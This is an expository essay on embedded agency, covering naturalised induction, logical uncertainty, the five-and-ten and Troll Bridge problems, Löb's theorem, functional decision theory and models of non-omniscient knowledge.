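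Soares gives the example of a box of ten prizes. An agent may take one prize, or it may do an enormous computation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's computing gives off too much heat. AIXI's hypotheses take only its actions as input, so none of them can describe a world where the result depends on how much computing the agent did before acting. Rob Bensinger calls learners with a strict boundary between themselves and their environment "Cartesian", and learners without one "naturalised".

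### What would a theory of naturalised induction have to specify?

Solomonoff's problem is exact because it specifies which environments are possible, how much weight each one has, and how to score an agent's predictions. Soares wants an equally exact problem for an agent computed by its own environment. Soares and Fallenstein list the same three requirements in their agenda.

Testing an agent against every possible program would be odd, since almost none of them contain the agent. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain an agent. A simulated world might run the agent's algorithm in another programming language, a million times more slowly, or in pieces on several machines. The possible environments should also include the real world, and Soares does not want to assume that current physics is correct, since scientists once had equally good reason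 to think the world was Newtonian.

A theory of learning also needs a simplicity prior, a set of starting weights that favours simple worlds. Solomonoff's weights depend on the length of a program that outputs the agent's observations. Physicists usually call a theory simple when its laws are short, but a program that outputs what one camera records must also specify where in the universe the camera is. Anyone choosing a prior over whole worlds has to decide how much this extra information counts.

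An agent inside its world is also harder to score, because it can improve its score by changing what it observes, while an agent outside can do so only by predicting better. For example, an agent inside could cover its camera and then correctly predict darkness forever. Soares asks whether agents should get credit for making their surroundings easier to predict, or for building new sensors. A theory would also have to score agents whose surroundings can damage or alter them.

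### The world is larger than the agent

Soares says that an agent inside its environment must reason about something larger than itself. He considers an agent that uses a limited version of Solomonoff induction, which caps the length of the programs and the number of steps each may run between turns. If the agent runs a million programs for 1,000 steps each, it needs about a billion steps per turn. A program that generates a world containing this agent must carry out the agent's steps, so it also needs at least a billion. But the agent considers only programs that need at most 1,000, so it gives "zero probability to its own existence". Raising the limit doesn't help, because the agent then needs more steps too.

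Memory leads to a similar problem. If an agent stored a complete record of the world it is in, that record would have to include the agent, and therefore the record itself. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent cannot store a complete record of itself.

The argument shows that a finite agent cannot simulate its whole world in full detail, but the agent could still have the right hypothesis, because a description can be much shorter than what it describes. A few lines of code, for example, can print the digits of pi forever. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe, yet be able to work out only roughly what follows. This agent would have logical uncertainty but no empirical uncertainty. Most agents have incomplete or wrong hypotheses, and would have to learn from them even if they could deduce every consequence.

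### The agent would have to compute itself

To use Bayes's theorem, the agent needs the likelihood, P(e | h). Suppose the hypothesis h describes a room that contains a lamp, a switch and the agent, and the evidence e is that the lamp is on at noon. The agent will press the switch only if its calculation of P(e | h) gives a high enough number. If it tries to calculate this by running h, it has to run a copy of itself that is also running h, which contains another copy, and so on.

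Counting the steps shows why this fails. If the agent needs T steps to get its answer, an exact run of h must include those T steps and at least one more for the lamp. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible. The same is true even if the room is the whole world.

This proves that the agent cannot find P(e | h) by exact simulation when e depends on the result of the same calculation. The proof does not apply to evidence that is independent of the result, such as the time of sunrise. If the agent's program makes it press the switch at noon whatever it believes, it can also predict the lamp by reading the program, without running anything. A reflective oracle would avoid the loop too.

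### A world that does the opposite

Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who has to map the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and then build the road so as to prove it wrong. A short diagonal argument makes the problem precise:

1. In each turn, the agent gives a probability p that the next bit will be a 1.
2. A device reads p. It outputs 0 if p is at least 1/2, and 1 if p is less than 1/2.
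3. The agent has therefore given the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, in this turn and in every other.

If the agent is a computer program, the device can be one too, like the opponent in matching pennies who runs the predictor's program. Some program of n bits then generates the whole sequence. On that sequence, Solomonoff's agent would give the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most n times, but the computable agent does so every turn. No computable agent can therefore match Solomonoff's guarantee on all computable sequences. Solomonoff's agent avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable, so a device that reversed its predictions would also be uncomputable and would not be among its hypotheses.

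Even a logically omniscient agent cannot have coherent credences in a world with this device if it is certain of the device's rule and knows its own credence p. If p is at least 1/2, the agent can deduce that the next bit is 0, so p should be 0. If p is less than 1/2, it can deduce that the next bit is 1, so p should be 1. No value of p is consistent, and more computing power would not change this.

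This contradiction requires a device that responds to the agent's exact credence. If the device tossed a fair coin whenever p was exactly 1/2, a credence of 1/2 would be correct. Reflective oracles avoid paradox in the same way.

### Is a theory of logical uncertainty necessary?

Soares and Fallenstein claim that such a theory seems necessary to *formalise the problem* of naturalised induction. The arguments about size and self-computation don't support this claim, because they concern what an agent can do when it faces the problem. Soares himself presents them this way when he writes that "solutions" will require agents to reason about environments they cannot compute.

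In Solomonoff's problem, an agent's score adds up its results over every possible program. Nobody can calculate this score, but it is well defined, even for an agent with little time and memory. Someone could state the problem of naturalised induction in the same way, from the point of view of a judge who knows how every agent would do in every world. Soares expects the right answers to his questions to be "almost certainly uncomputable", which is consistent with stating the problem this way.

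In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made a proposal along these lines, in which a designer chooses the best program to place in the world. Soares objects that it takes the designer's beliefs about the world as given, when a theory of induction should supply them. Demski and Garrabrant object that real agents cannot step outside the universe to think about how to think. Both objections seem fair, but neither is about needing a theory of logical uncertainty to state the proposal.

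With a complete theory of logical uncertainty, an agent would know how confident to be about the output of any program, given the time it had spent on the question. The agent in the room could then estimate P(e | h) reasonably well without running a copy of itself. But it could not say how likely it is that a given world contains it without a definition of "contains". It would also still need a simplicity prior for whole worlds, and the theory would not settle whether an agent that covers its camera deserves a high score. All three of Soares's questions would therefore remain. The Alignment Forum's overview *Naturalized Induction* likewise treats logical uncertainty as a different approach to choosing hypotheses and priors, and uses the term "naturalized induction" only for the question of how an AI should conceive of nature and its own place in it.

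The agenda's case is stronger if "necessary" applies to solutions for agents with limited computing power. The reasoner who could not trace her two blueprints learned nothing from seeing where the ball came out, and an agent inside a complicated world will often be in the same position. Such an agent needs either a way to estimate what its hypotheses imply or hypotheses whose implications it can work out.

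### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

If an agent can consider only simple hypotheses, all of them may be false. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the agent's credences may then swing back and forth for ever. Suppose an agent starts out thinking a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, but the coin is fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. When heads are four ahead, the agent is almost 99% confident that the chance is 3/4, and when tails are four ahead, it is equally confident of 1/4. Because the coin is fair, the lead will keep switching between heads and tails, so the agent never settles on either hypothesis.

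The agent can still predict almost as well as its best hypothesis, even if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose it starts with a million equally weighted hypotheses, and its penalty each turn is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so 1 for a probability of 1/2, 2 for 1/4 and 3 for 1/8. Its total penalty will never exceed that of its best hypothesis by more than about 20, because 2^20 is about a million. But against the device that reverses predictions, this implies only that none of the agent's hypotheses does much better than the agent, which can still predict badly.

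Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis leave part of the world undescribed. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over all possible observations, whereas an ordinary hypothesis is a single distribution. The agent judges each plan by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

Suppose an agent can bet $1 at even odds on each of 100 bits, or decline. All the odd-numbered bits are 0, and the even-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. The partial hypothesis "every odd-numbered bit is 0" contains every distribution in which those bits are 0, with no restriction on the others. The agent can guarantee itself $50 by betting on 0 for the odd-numbered bits and declining the rest. An ordinary Bayesian also needs a probability for each even-numbered bit. If she always bets on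 the value she thinks more likely, and the device that reverses predictions produces the even-numbered bits, she loses $50 on them and ends with no net gain.

An infra-Bayesian agent can start with many partial hypotheses and learn which to rely on. If early mistakes do no permanent harm and certain other conditions hold, its average result will eventually be at least about as good as the best result guaranteed by any true hypothesis among them. The agent can therefore learn about a world that is larger than itself, or that contains a copy of it, without a complete model of that world.

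This approach still requires omniscience, though about a smaller subject, since the agent must know what each partial hypothesis implies. It is also little help to an agent that has traced half of a machine's blueprint. The agent can adopt the hypothesis that the ball goes left with a probability of at least 0.8, but the theory gives it no way to judge whether half a trace justifies that number.

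Kosoy later developed a version, called infra-Bayesian physicalism, that directly addresses naturalised induction. Its hypotheses concern both the physical world and the outputs of programs, and a world counts as running a program when its state depends on the program's output. This gives the agenda's claim some support, because uncertainty about computations is part of how the problem is stated, and Kosoy uses it to answer Soares's question about which worlds contain the agent.

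### Universes that contain an omniscient agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes the opposite approach and puts an agent with unlimited computing power inside the world. Each hypothesis is a program for a whole universe, which outputs the agent's actions as well as its observations. Shorter programs get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. The agent learns about its own behaviour the same way it learns about everything else, by predicting it and updating on what happens.

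Weighting whole universes changes what an agent expects of others. Suppose the agent and a second agent in its universe each have a program that takes 1,000 bits to describe. If the two programs are unrelated, describing both takes about 2,000 bits. If the second agent is a copy, describing both takes only slightly more than 1,000, because the same code can serve for both. The prior therefore gives more weight to universes that contain similar agents, and an agent can treat its own behaviour as evidence of what others will do. AIXI has no beliefs about its own program, so it cannot learn about others in this way.

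A universe that contains such an agent has to compute the agent's predictions, which are an average over all the universes the agent considers, including that one. The computation therefore depends on its own result. To resolve this circularity, the paper introduces an oracle called the reflective universal inductor. A program can query the oracle to find out whether the average gives the next bit a probability above a given number, and the universes in the average may themselves contain programs that query it. The paper proves that an oracle with consistent answers exists. With such an oracle, the agent's predictions are almost certain to approach the true probabilities in any universe in the class.

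Unlike a reflective oracle, this oracle does not assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never stop. In return, every agent that uses it must have the same prior. Each agent can also ask it only a limited number of questions before each action, so the agent can plan only a fixed number of turns ahead.

The framework is a counterexample to the strongest reading of the agenda's claim, because it formally defines a problem of learning from inside a world and needs no theory of logical uncertainty to do so. Its agents are incomputable, and more thinking would not improve their predictions. The paper says that any practical approximation would probably lack a hypothesis that fits the true universe, and it leaves open how much worse the agents would perform as a result.

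It is less clear whether the formal problem is the one Soares wanted. Each universe outputs a single sequence in which the agent's actions and observations alternate. The person who sets up the problem has therefore decided which parts of the world are the agent's actions and which are its observations, and a theory of naturalised induction was supposed to explain how to make that decision. The framework includes no method for finding the agent among a universe's atoms.

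The omniscient agent may also be uncertain about what it will do next, but only because it does not know which universe it is in, and therefore which program it is running. This uncertainty is empirical, so observation can reduce it. If the agent learned exactly which deterministic program it was running, it would know its next action before choosing it. A person who has the full code of a chess program, by contrast, knows which program it is and can still be uncertain about its next move.

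## Why is the assumption an obstacle to reasoning about one's own choices?

A logically omniscient agent that knows its own program and its inputs also knows what it will do before it weighs its options. Suppose such an agent is deterministic, wants only money, and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows that it will take the $10. To see why this is the better choice, it has to work out what would happen if it took the $5, which it is certain it won't do.

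The agent cannot use conditional probabilities to work out what it would end up with if it took the $5. Let A be "I take the $5" and B be "I end up with $5". Then P(B | A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). The agent gives A a probability of 0, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false first part is always true. The agent never takes the $5, so "if I take the $5, I get $5" is true, but so is "if I take the $5, I get a million dollars". The agent therefore can't tell what it would get by taking the $5 just from which of these conditionals are true.

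Philosophers distinguish "would" from the "if … then" of logic. On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. This works for most everyday cases, but if A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and both philosophers count the statement as true whatever B is. A stray cosmic ray could make a robot's arm pick up the wrong bill. But if a fixed program outputs "10" on a given input, it is impossible for it to output "5" on that input, just as it is impossible for 678 × 987 to equal 669168.

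Yet people seem able to tell good statements of this kind from bad ones. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P = NP were true, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That if-then statement would still seem right after somebody proved that P = NP is false.

### The five-and-ten problem

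An agent that reasons about its options by ordinary logic may choose the wrong bill without making a single logical mistake. Demski and Garrabrant show this with two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world program pays whatever is on the bill that the agent takes. The agent's program has three steps:

1. Spend a fixed amount of time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
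2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, although one might expect the search to find nothing in favour of the $5 and the agent to take the $10. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 about proof systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

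The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".

1. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P is true".
2. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. From L and this fact, it can prove P.
3. By assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, P is true.
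4. This is exactly what L states, so the system has proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

Now let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable and the agent's search finds a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
2. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
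4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning, since it only concerns two short programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would bring nothing. That statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Further thought will not correct the error, because the statement the agent proved is true.

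The program may seem rigged, since it takes the $10 only by default. A fairer program would search for any proof about the payoffs, starting with the shortest, and take the bill that the proof shows is worth more. This agent takes the $10, because the proof that each bill is worth its face value is very short. But suppose a long and complicated program produces the same payments. An ordinary proof must now trace all of that program's steps, while the spurious proof is barely longer than before, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

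Soares and Fallenstein discuss an algorithm that avoids the trap. An agent using it goes through a list of possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If the agent could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a falsehood. It would then take that action, or another that it had proved equally good. So if the proof system is consistent, either the agent gets the best outcome on the list or there is no action that it can prove it won't take. In the second case, its proofs about where its actions lead don't rest on a proof that it won't take them.

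The algorithm needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, so no computer can run it. It also fails when it evaluates a different program. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and some program always chooses Low. The algorithm can prove that this program never chooses Medium. Since an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, the algorithm can also prove that if the program chooses Medium, it gets 3. It may therefore identify Medium as the program's best action.

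The algorithm works for an agent that cannot prove what it will do. A logically omniscient agent lacks this protection because it knows every truth about its own program, including those that a given proof system cannot prove.

### An offer that an omniscient agent cannot evaluate

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, that leads to a contradiction. The safe option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

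| What the program chooses | Value of the safe option | Value of the risky option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1 | Risky |
| Risky | 1/2 | 0 | Safe |

Suppose a deterministic agent must choose between a safe option and a risky one, and whichever it chooses, the other is better. It cannot both know the value of each option and always take the better one, however much computing power it has.

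But no agent can collect the 1, because any agent that takes the risky option has a program that chooses it. An agent that considers what it would get if its program chose the risky option would find that the answer is 0, so it could take the 1/2 without contradiction. The contradiction arises only if the agent holds its program's choice fixed while it imagines acting differently. Oesterheld and colleagues do not define rewards for options that an agent doesn't take, and the bounded agents in their theory can learn from experience to take the safe option.

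They call the offer extreme and unrealistic, but point out that games have similar features. Each player reasons about what the other will choose, and may benefit from proving the other's beliefs wrong.

### Playing against a copy

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players are identical deterministic programs, they know this, and they play once without communicating.

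Causal decision theory evaluates an action by intervention, which means the agent imagines changing its own action while holding fixed everything that the action does not physically cause, including the copy's choice. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is always better by 1, so both programs defect and get 1 each.

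Causal decision theory can handle the choice between the $5 and $10 bills because an intervention sets the action directly and does not divide by its probability. An agent that knows it will take the $10 can still calculate that it would get $5 if it took the other bill. But when the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, the calculation includes impossible outcomes, since one program cannot cooperate while an identical one defects.

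Many decision theorists, including Lewis, accept the calculation and hold that defecting is rational, because it pays more whatever the copy does. Others, including Soares and Fallenstein, think the two choices have to match, so the only possible payoffs are 2 and 1. Soares and Fallenstein also claim in their agenda that counterfactual reasoning needs a theory of logical uncertainty. Someone who accepts causal decision theory has less reason to accept this claim, because they have much less need of logical counterfactuals.

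A logical counterfactual that changes the agent's output to "cooperate" has to specify what every other program in the situation would then do, without altering the rules or the payoffs. This is easy for an exact copy, which would also cooperate. But suppose the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the two matched less than 75% of the time, defecting would be better. The agent therefore needs a fairly accurate idea of how the opponent's choice depends on its own.

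An agent that is unsure of its own choice can use conditional probabilities to calculate how likely its opponent is to cooperate, first given that the agent cooperates and then given that it defects. A logically omniscient agent already knows which it will choose, so it assigns the other choice probability 0, and the probability conditional on that choice is 0/0, which is undefined.

### Functional decision theory

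Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function that several physical systems may compute. The agent intervenes on the variable for that computation, so it imagines changing the output in all of those systems at once and works out which output would have the best results. Soares and Fallenstein credit the underlying idea to Wei Dai and Yudkowsky, who arrived at it independently.

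This gives sensible answers to the simple problems. The agent takes the $10 bill. Against a copy of itself, the output "cooperate" leads to a payoff of 2 and "defect" leads to 1, so the agent cooperates. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, changing the output to "risky" also changes the value of the risky option to 0, so the agent takes the safe option.

The main objection is that the theory depends on logical counterfactuals but has no general method for working them out. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that they did not yet know of a formal method suitable for decision theory.

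Exact copies are easier to handle than agents that base their decisions on a rough model of the first agent. If the first agent's output were different, it is unclear whether the model's output would be too. The theory also does not specify what else in logic or arithmetic would change, as with the product of 678 and 987. Soares and Fallenstein admit that such questions may not be meaningful, and that no satisfactory general method may exist.

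### What does an omniscient agent use counterfactuals for?

People also use counterfactuals to learn from the past. An economist may ask what would have happened if the US government had rescued the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, and use the answer to predict the next crisis. Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) prove in *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* that a logically omniscient agent gains nothing by doing this.

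In their model, every hypothesis is a set of possible histories and has a weight. The agent drops each hypothesis that the facts refute and makes predictions with the rest. To judge what would have happened in another history, it consults the hypotheses that are compatible with both the facts and that history.

Suppose the economist starts with two rules, "rescues calm markets" and "rescues never calm markets". She then sees an earlier rescue calm a market, which refutes the second rule. She concludes that rescuing Lehman would have calmed the market in 2008, and adds this to her data as if she had seen it happen. The new entry could only refute the second rule, which she has already dropped, so her predictions stay the same.

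The general proof works the same way. The agent may add a counterfactual conclusion to its data only if it is certain of that conclusion, which requires that every hypothesis that disagrees already has zero weight. Treating the conclusion as data therefore eliminates no hypothesis that still has weight.

Di Tillio and colleagues compare this to a theorem Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s, which shows that logicians can prove without intermediate results anything they can prove with them. Intermediate results can still make proofs much shorter, and counterfactuals may likewise help people who can't see every consequence of their beliefs. Di Tillio and colleagues suggest that a person may think of a new hypothesis only after spelling out what would have happened.

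The theorem applies to agents who give weight to general rules, but a strict Bayesian gives weight only to complete histories. No complete history contains both the bankruptcy and the rescue, so once Lehman has failed, a strict Bayesian has no beliefs about what a rescue would have done. The agent with the two bills divides by zero because of the same gap. A general rule such as "whoever takes a bill gets its face value" can fill the gap, because it fits a history in which the agent takes the $10 and also covers one in which it takes the $5. An omniscient agent can use such a rule because the model treats its action as an ordinary fact about history, which does not follow from a known program.

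The theorem also covers only prediction. Di Tillio and colleagues stress that anyone making a decision has to connect possible acts with their consequences, and that this requires counterfactual reasoning. So even an omniscient agent needs counterfactuals to choose, though it can do without them when it only observes the world.

### Counterfactuals in games

A player who plans to make one move has to judge what would happen if she made another. Models that Stalnaker developed in the 1990s include states in which she chooses differently. To evaluate a different strategy, she changes her own and keeps everyone else's the same. Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, calls this a unilateral deviation and notes that most of classical game theory allows no other kind. The player's alternatives are never logically impossible, even if she is omniscient, because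 the model does not include the program that produces her choice.

When players move in turn, they also need beliefs about how others would react to a surprise. Suppose Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and either can stop the game:

| What happens | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 1 |
| Ann continues, Bob stops | 1 | 4 |
| Both continue, then Ann stops | 5 | 3 |
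| Both continue, then Ann continues again | 4 | 6 |

By backward induction, Ann would stop at her last move, because 5 is more than 4. Bob should therefore stop before that and take 4 instead of 3, and Ann should stop at once and take 2 instead of 1.

But this assumes that Bob would still think Ann rational after she had continued, even though he was sure that a rational Ann would not continue. He might instead decide that she is not rational. If he thinks the probability that she will continue again is more than 1/3, he expects more than 4 from continuing himself. If Ann foresees this, she expects 5 from continuing, so continuing is the rational choice.

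Stalnaker's models therefore include each player's disposition to revise her beliefs after a surprise. The players' belief in each other's rationality does not determine these dispositions, so it does not guarantee the backward induction result. Di Tillio and colleagues show one way to recover that result. Suppose the players give weight only to hypotheses of the form "everyone follows backward induction in the last n moves". Ann's surprising first move refutes the hypothesis about the last three moves, but not those about the last two or the last one. Bob still expects her to stop at the last move, so he stops.

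A unilateral deviation changes one player's choice and holds the other's fixed, so it cannot represent a game against a copy, in which both choices change together. Fourny drops unilateral deviations, so that a player can reason "If I were to defect, the opponent would defect as well." In every possible world, his players are rational and know everyone's strategies. They rule out outcomes in rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee at least 1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes where one player gets 0. With only the other two outcomes left, cooperating guarantees 2, which rules out mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation.

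If a player is rational in every possible world, a world in which she chooses badly is impossible, but she has to consider that world to see that the choice is bad. Fourny therefore weakens the players' logical omniscience as they consider counterfactuals within counterfactuals, until they reach worlds where anything is possible. He conjectures, but does not prove, that knowledge of all strategies, full logical omniscience and rationality in every world cannot all hold at once.

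### Is it enough to drop omniscience?

Demski and Garrabrant argue that "rejecting logical omniscience doesn't eliminate the issue". The agent that takes the $5 is already a program with a limited search, and it makes the wrong choice because it finds one particular proof.

Adding some uncertainty about the hardware avoids division by zero, but the resulting beliefs can still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects that if it goes right, it will be insane and harm will follow, so it goes left even if the right-hand path is better.

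The agent could instead learn by occasionally taking a random action. It must not be able to predict when these actions will come, or it could treat them as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. But even unpredictable trials can mislead it. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a small chance of a random theft but would not hire an agent that steals on purpose. From its random thefts, the agent could learn that stealing is profitable, although it would not get the job if it chose to steal for that reason.

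Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem is harder to escape. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the agent's reason counts as bad if its proof system is inconsistent, meaning that the system can prove a contradiction. The agent takes whichever action it can prove has the higher payoff. Let Q be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

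1. Suppose Q is provable and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0. It can therefore prove two different payoffs for crossing. The system can also prove that the agent crosses, by tracing its program, so it can prove a contradiction.
3. The system is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.
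5. The agent proves that crossing pays −10 and staying pays 0, so it stays.

If the proof system is consistent, as nearly everyone believes Peano arithmetic is, the agent could have crossed and got 10. But its caution is understandable. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

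An agent that weighs probabilities can also refuse to cross the bridge, even though it should be able to accept a tiny risk for a large gain. To avoid dividing by zero, such an agent can follow a rule called playing chicken: if it is certain it won't take an action, it immediately takes it. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. A similar argument then makes the agent certain that crossing will end badly, however unlikely it thinks it is to cross for that reason. It refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its score by only a millionth of a point. This happens even if the agent isn't omniscient, as long as it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one.

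Probabilities do help with some other problems that Löb's theorem creates. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. The theorem seriously obstructed earlier work on agents that rely on proofs, but the paper sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

Demski and Garrabrant also give a more general reason why limited computing power is not the main problem. Expected utility theory starts with a function from actions to outcomes and recommends the action with the best expected outcome. A bounded version of the theory would estimate this function with little computation. But an agent inside its world has no such function to estimate, because there is only one world and the agent takes only one action in it. People who write down a decision problem create the function by describing a world with the agent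 left out. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that agents inside their world have to solve problems that are "different in kind" from those that Bayesian theory solves.

A complete theory of logical uncertainty may be necessary for counterfactual reasoning, but it is not enough. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent only has to compare two amounts of money, yet even with such a theory it might still expect something absurd from choosing the bill it is unlikely to take.

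### Learning counterfactuals or avoiding them

One response is to stop looking for the correct counterfactuals. Demski (2021) argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that they are subjective, like credences. The probability axioms constrain how a person's credences fit together but leave open how confident she should be that it will rain. Similarly, a theory of counterfactuals could let agents start with almost any expectations about their options, subject to a few constraints. One is that if an agent believes B would happen if it did A, and it does A, then B must happen. An agent can therefore test its expectations by acting on them.

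Demski also argues for a stronger constraint, that the value an agent expects an action to have should equal the value it expects conditional on taking the action. He says he can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose two expectations differ. But an agent that works out one from the other fails Troll Bridge again.

His solution is to keep the two expectations separate but have them agree in real situations. Suppose both give crossing a value of 10. In the troll argument, the agent must imagine having proved Q. The conditional expectation then drops to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent therefore still crosses in the imagined case, its proof system need not be inconsistent, and the troll leaves the bridge alone. The step from "Q is provable" to "Q is true" fails, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

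This would be an elegant solution, but Demski says he has not yet constructed a theory that works like this. Such a theory would have to make the two expectations converge through learning, without a rule forcing them to be equal. Learning also has limits when mistakes are permanent. An agent that tried every action at random would eventually press a button that destroyed the world, so Demski prefers agents that experiment only when the information seems worth the risk.

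Jessica Taylor would rather avoid logical counterfactuals. In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she argues that nobody has given a good account of them and that, in a sense, nobody could, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually leads to a contradiction. Under one of her alternatives, counterfactual nonrealism, an agent's options are only the actions it is still uncertain about while believing it controls which one it takes. An omniscient agent would have no options in this sense, so the view supports the agenda's claim that a theory of choice needs logical uncertainty. But Taylor concedes in the comments that this approach probably has to play chicken, and that Troll Bridge is a problem for approaches that do.

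Her other alternative, policy-dependent source code, changes the program along with the action. The agent asks what would happen if it had a program that took the $5. Even an omniscient agent can consider this, because a world with a different program in it is logically possible. This counts against the agenda's claim, because the agent's options no longer depend on uncertainty about logic. But many programs would take the $5, and the theory has to specify which one to imagine. If the agent is playing against a copy of itself, the theory also has to specify whether the copy's program would change too, as it might if somebody had installed both from the same file. A bounded agent would still have to estimate what each alternative program leads to, often without being able to run it.

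## How much logical competence can a model of belief keep?

Ravi knows that it is Sunday (p) and that if it is Sunday, the shop is shut (if p then q). He has not concluded that the shop is shut (q), and is walking there to buy milk. This is impossible in Hintikka's models, where agents know everything that follows from what they know.

A model in which Ravi can miss the conclusion is easy to build, but one in which he can miss it and still count as someone who can reason is much harder. He would probably see his mistake within a second if a friend asked where he was going, so a good model should distinguish him from someone who can't follow "if … then" at all.

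### Four ways to model a missed conclusion

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to let agents miss consequences of what they know. The most direct is to list the sentences that the agent knows. Ravi's list contains p and "if p then q" but not q. A list can contain any combination of sentences, so he could also know "p and q" without knowing "q and p". The list shows what he knows but not why, and nobody can use it to predict what else he will miss.

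In another approach, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world open to him and he is also aware of it. The shop is shut in every world open to Ravi, but he does not know this because he is not aware of the sentence "the shop is shut". This works only if the modeller chooses individually which sentences Ravi is aware of. Economists usually assume that someone is aware of a sentence exactly when he is aware of all the basic claims in it. Ravi is aware of "if it is Sunday, the shop is shut", so on this assumption he is also aware of "the shop is shut" and therefore knows it. The agents in Guerdjikova and colleagues' 2026 model cannot make Ravi's mistake either, at least with concepts they have.

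In the algorithmic approach, the agent has a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?", and he knows the sentences that get a "yes". If Ravi's procedure only looks up sentences he has stored, it returns "yes" for p and for "if p then q", and "?" for q. This approach is useful when the modeller knows how the agent thinks. For example, researchers who study secure communication often assume an eavesdropper who can take messages apart and use any key she has, but cannot break the encryption. She can read a message exactly when a search using those steps finds it.

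The last approach is Hintikka's own, which adds impossible worlds. Suppose Ravi has ruled out all but two worlds. Both p and "if p then q" are true in each of them, but q is true in only one. Ravi then knows p and "if p then q" but does not know q.

Impossible worlds are a natural way to model someone who wonders whether a large number is prime. She considers it possible that the number is prime and possible that it is not, though one of these is impossible. In an awareness model built by someone who knows that the number is prime, it is prime in every world she considers possible. She fails to know this only because the modeller has left the sentence "the number is prime" out of the set of sentences she is aware of.

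### When are the four approaches equivalent?

For all-or-nothing knowledge, the four approaches can represent the same agents. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that, for any finite list of sentences, each approach has a model of an agent who knows those sentences and no others. With impossible worlds, the modeller gives the agent a single open world in which only the listed sentences are true. In the awareness model, the agent has no open worlds, so every sentence is trivially true in all of them and what he knows depends only on what he is aware of. Because an agent can know any finite list of sentences and nothing else, no principle about knowledge holds in every model, not even that someone who knows "p and q" knows p.

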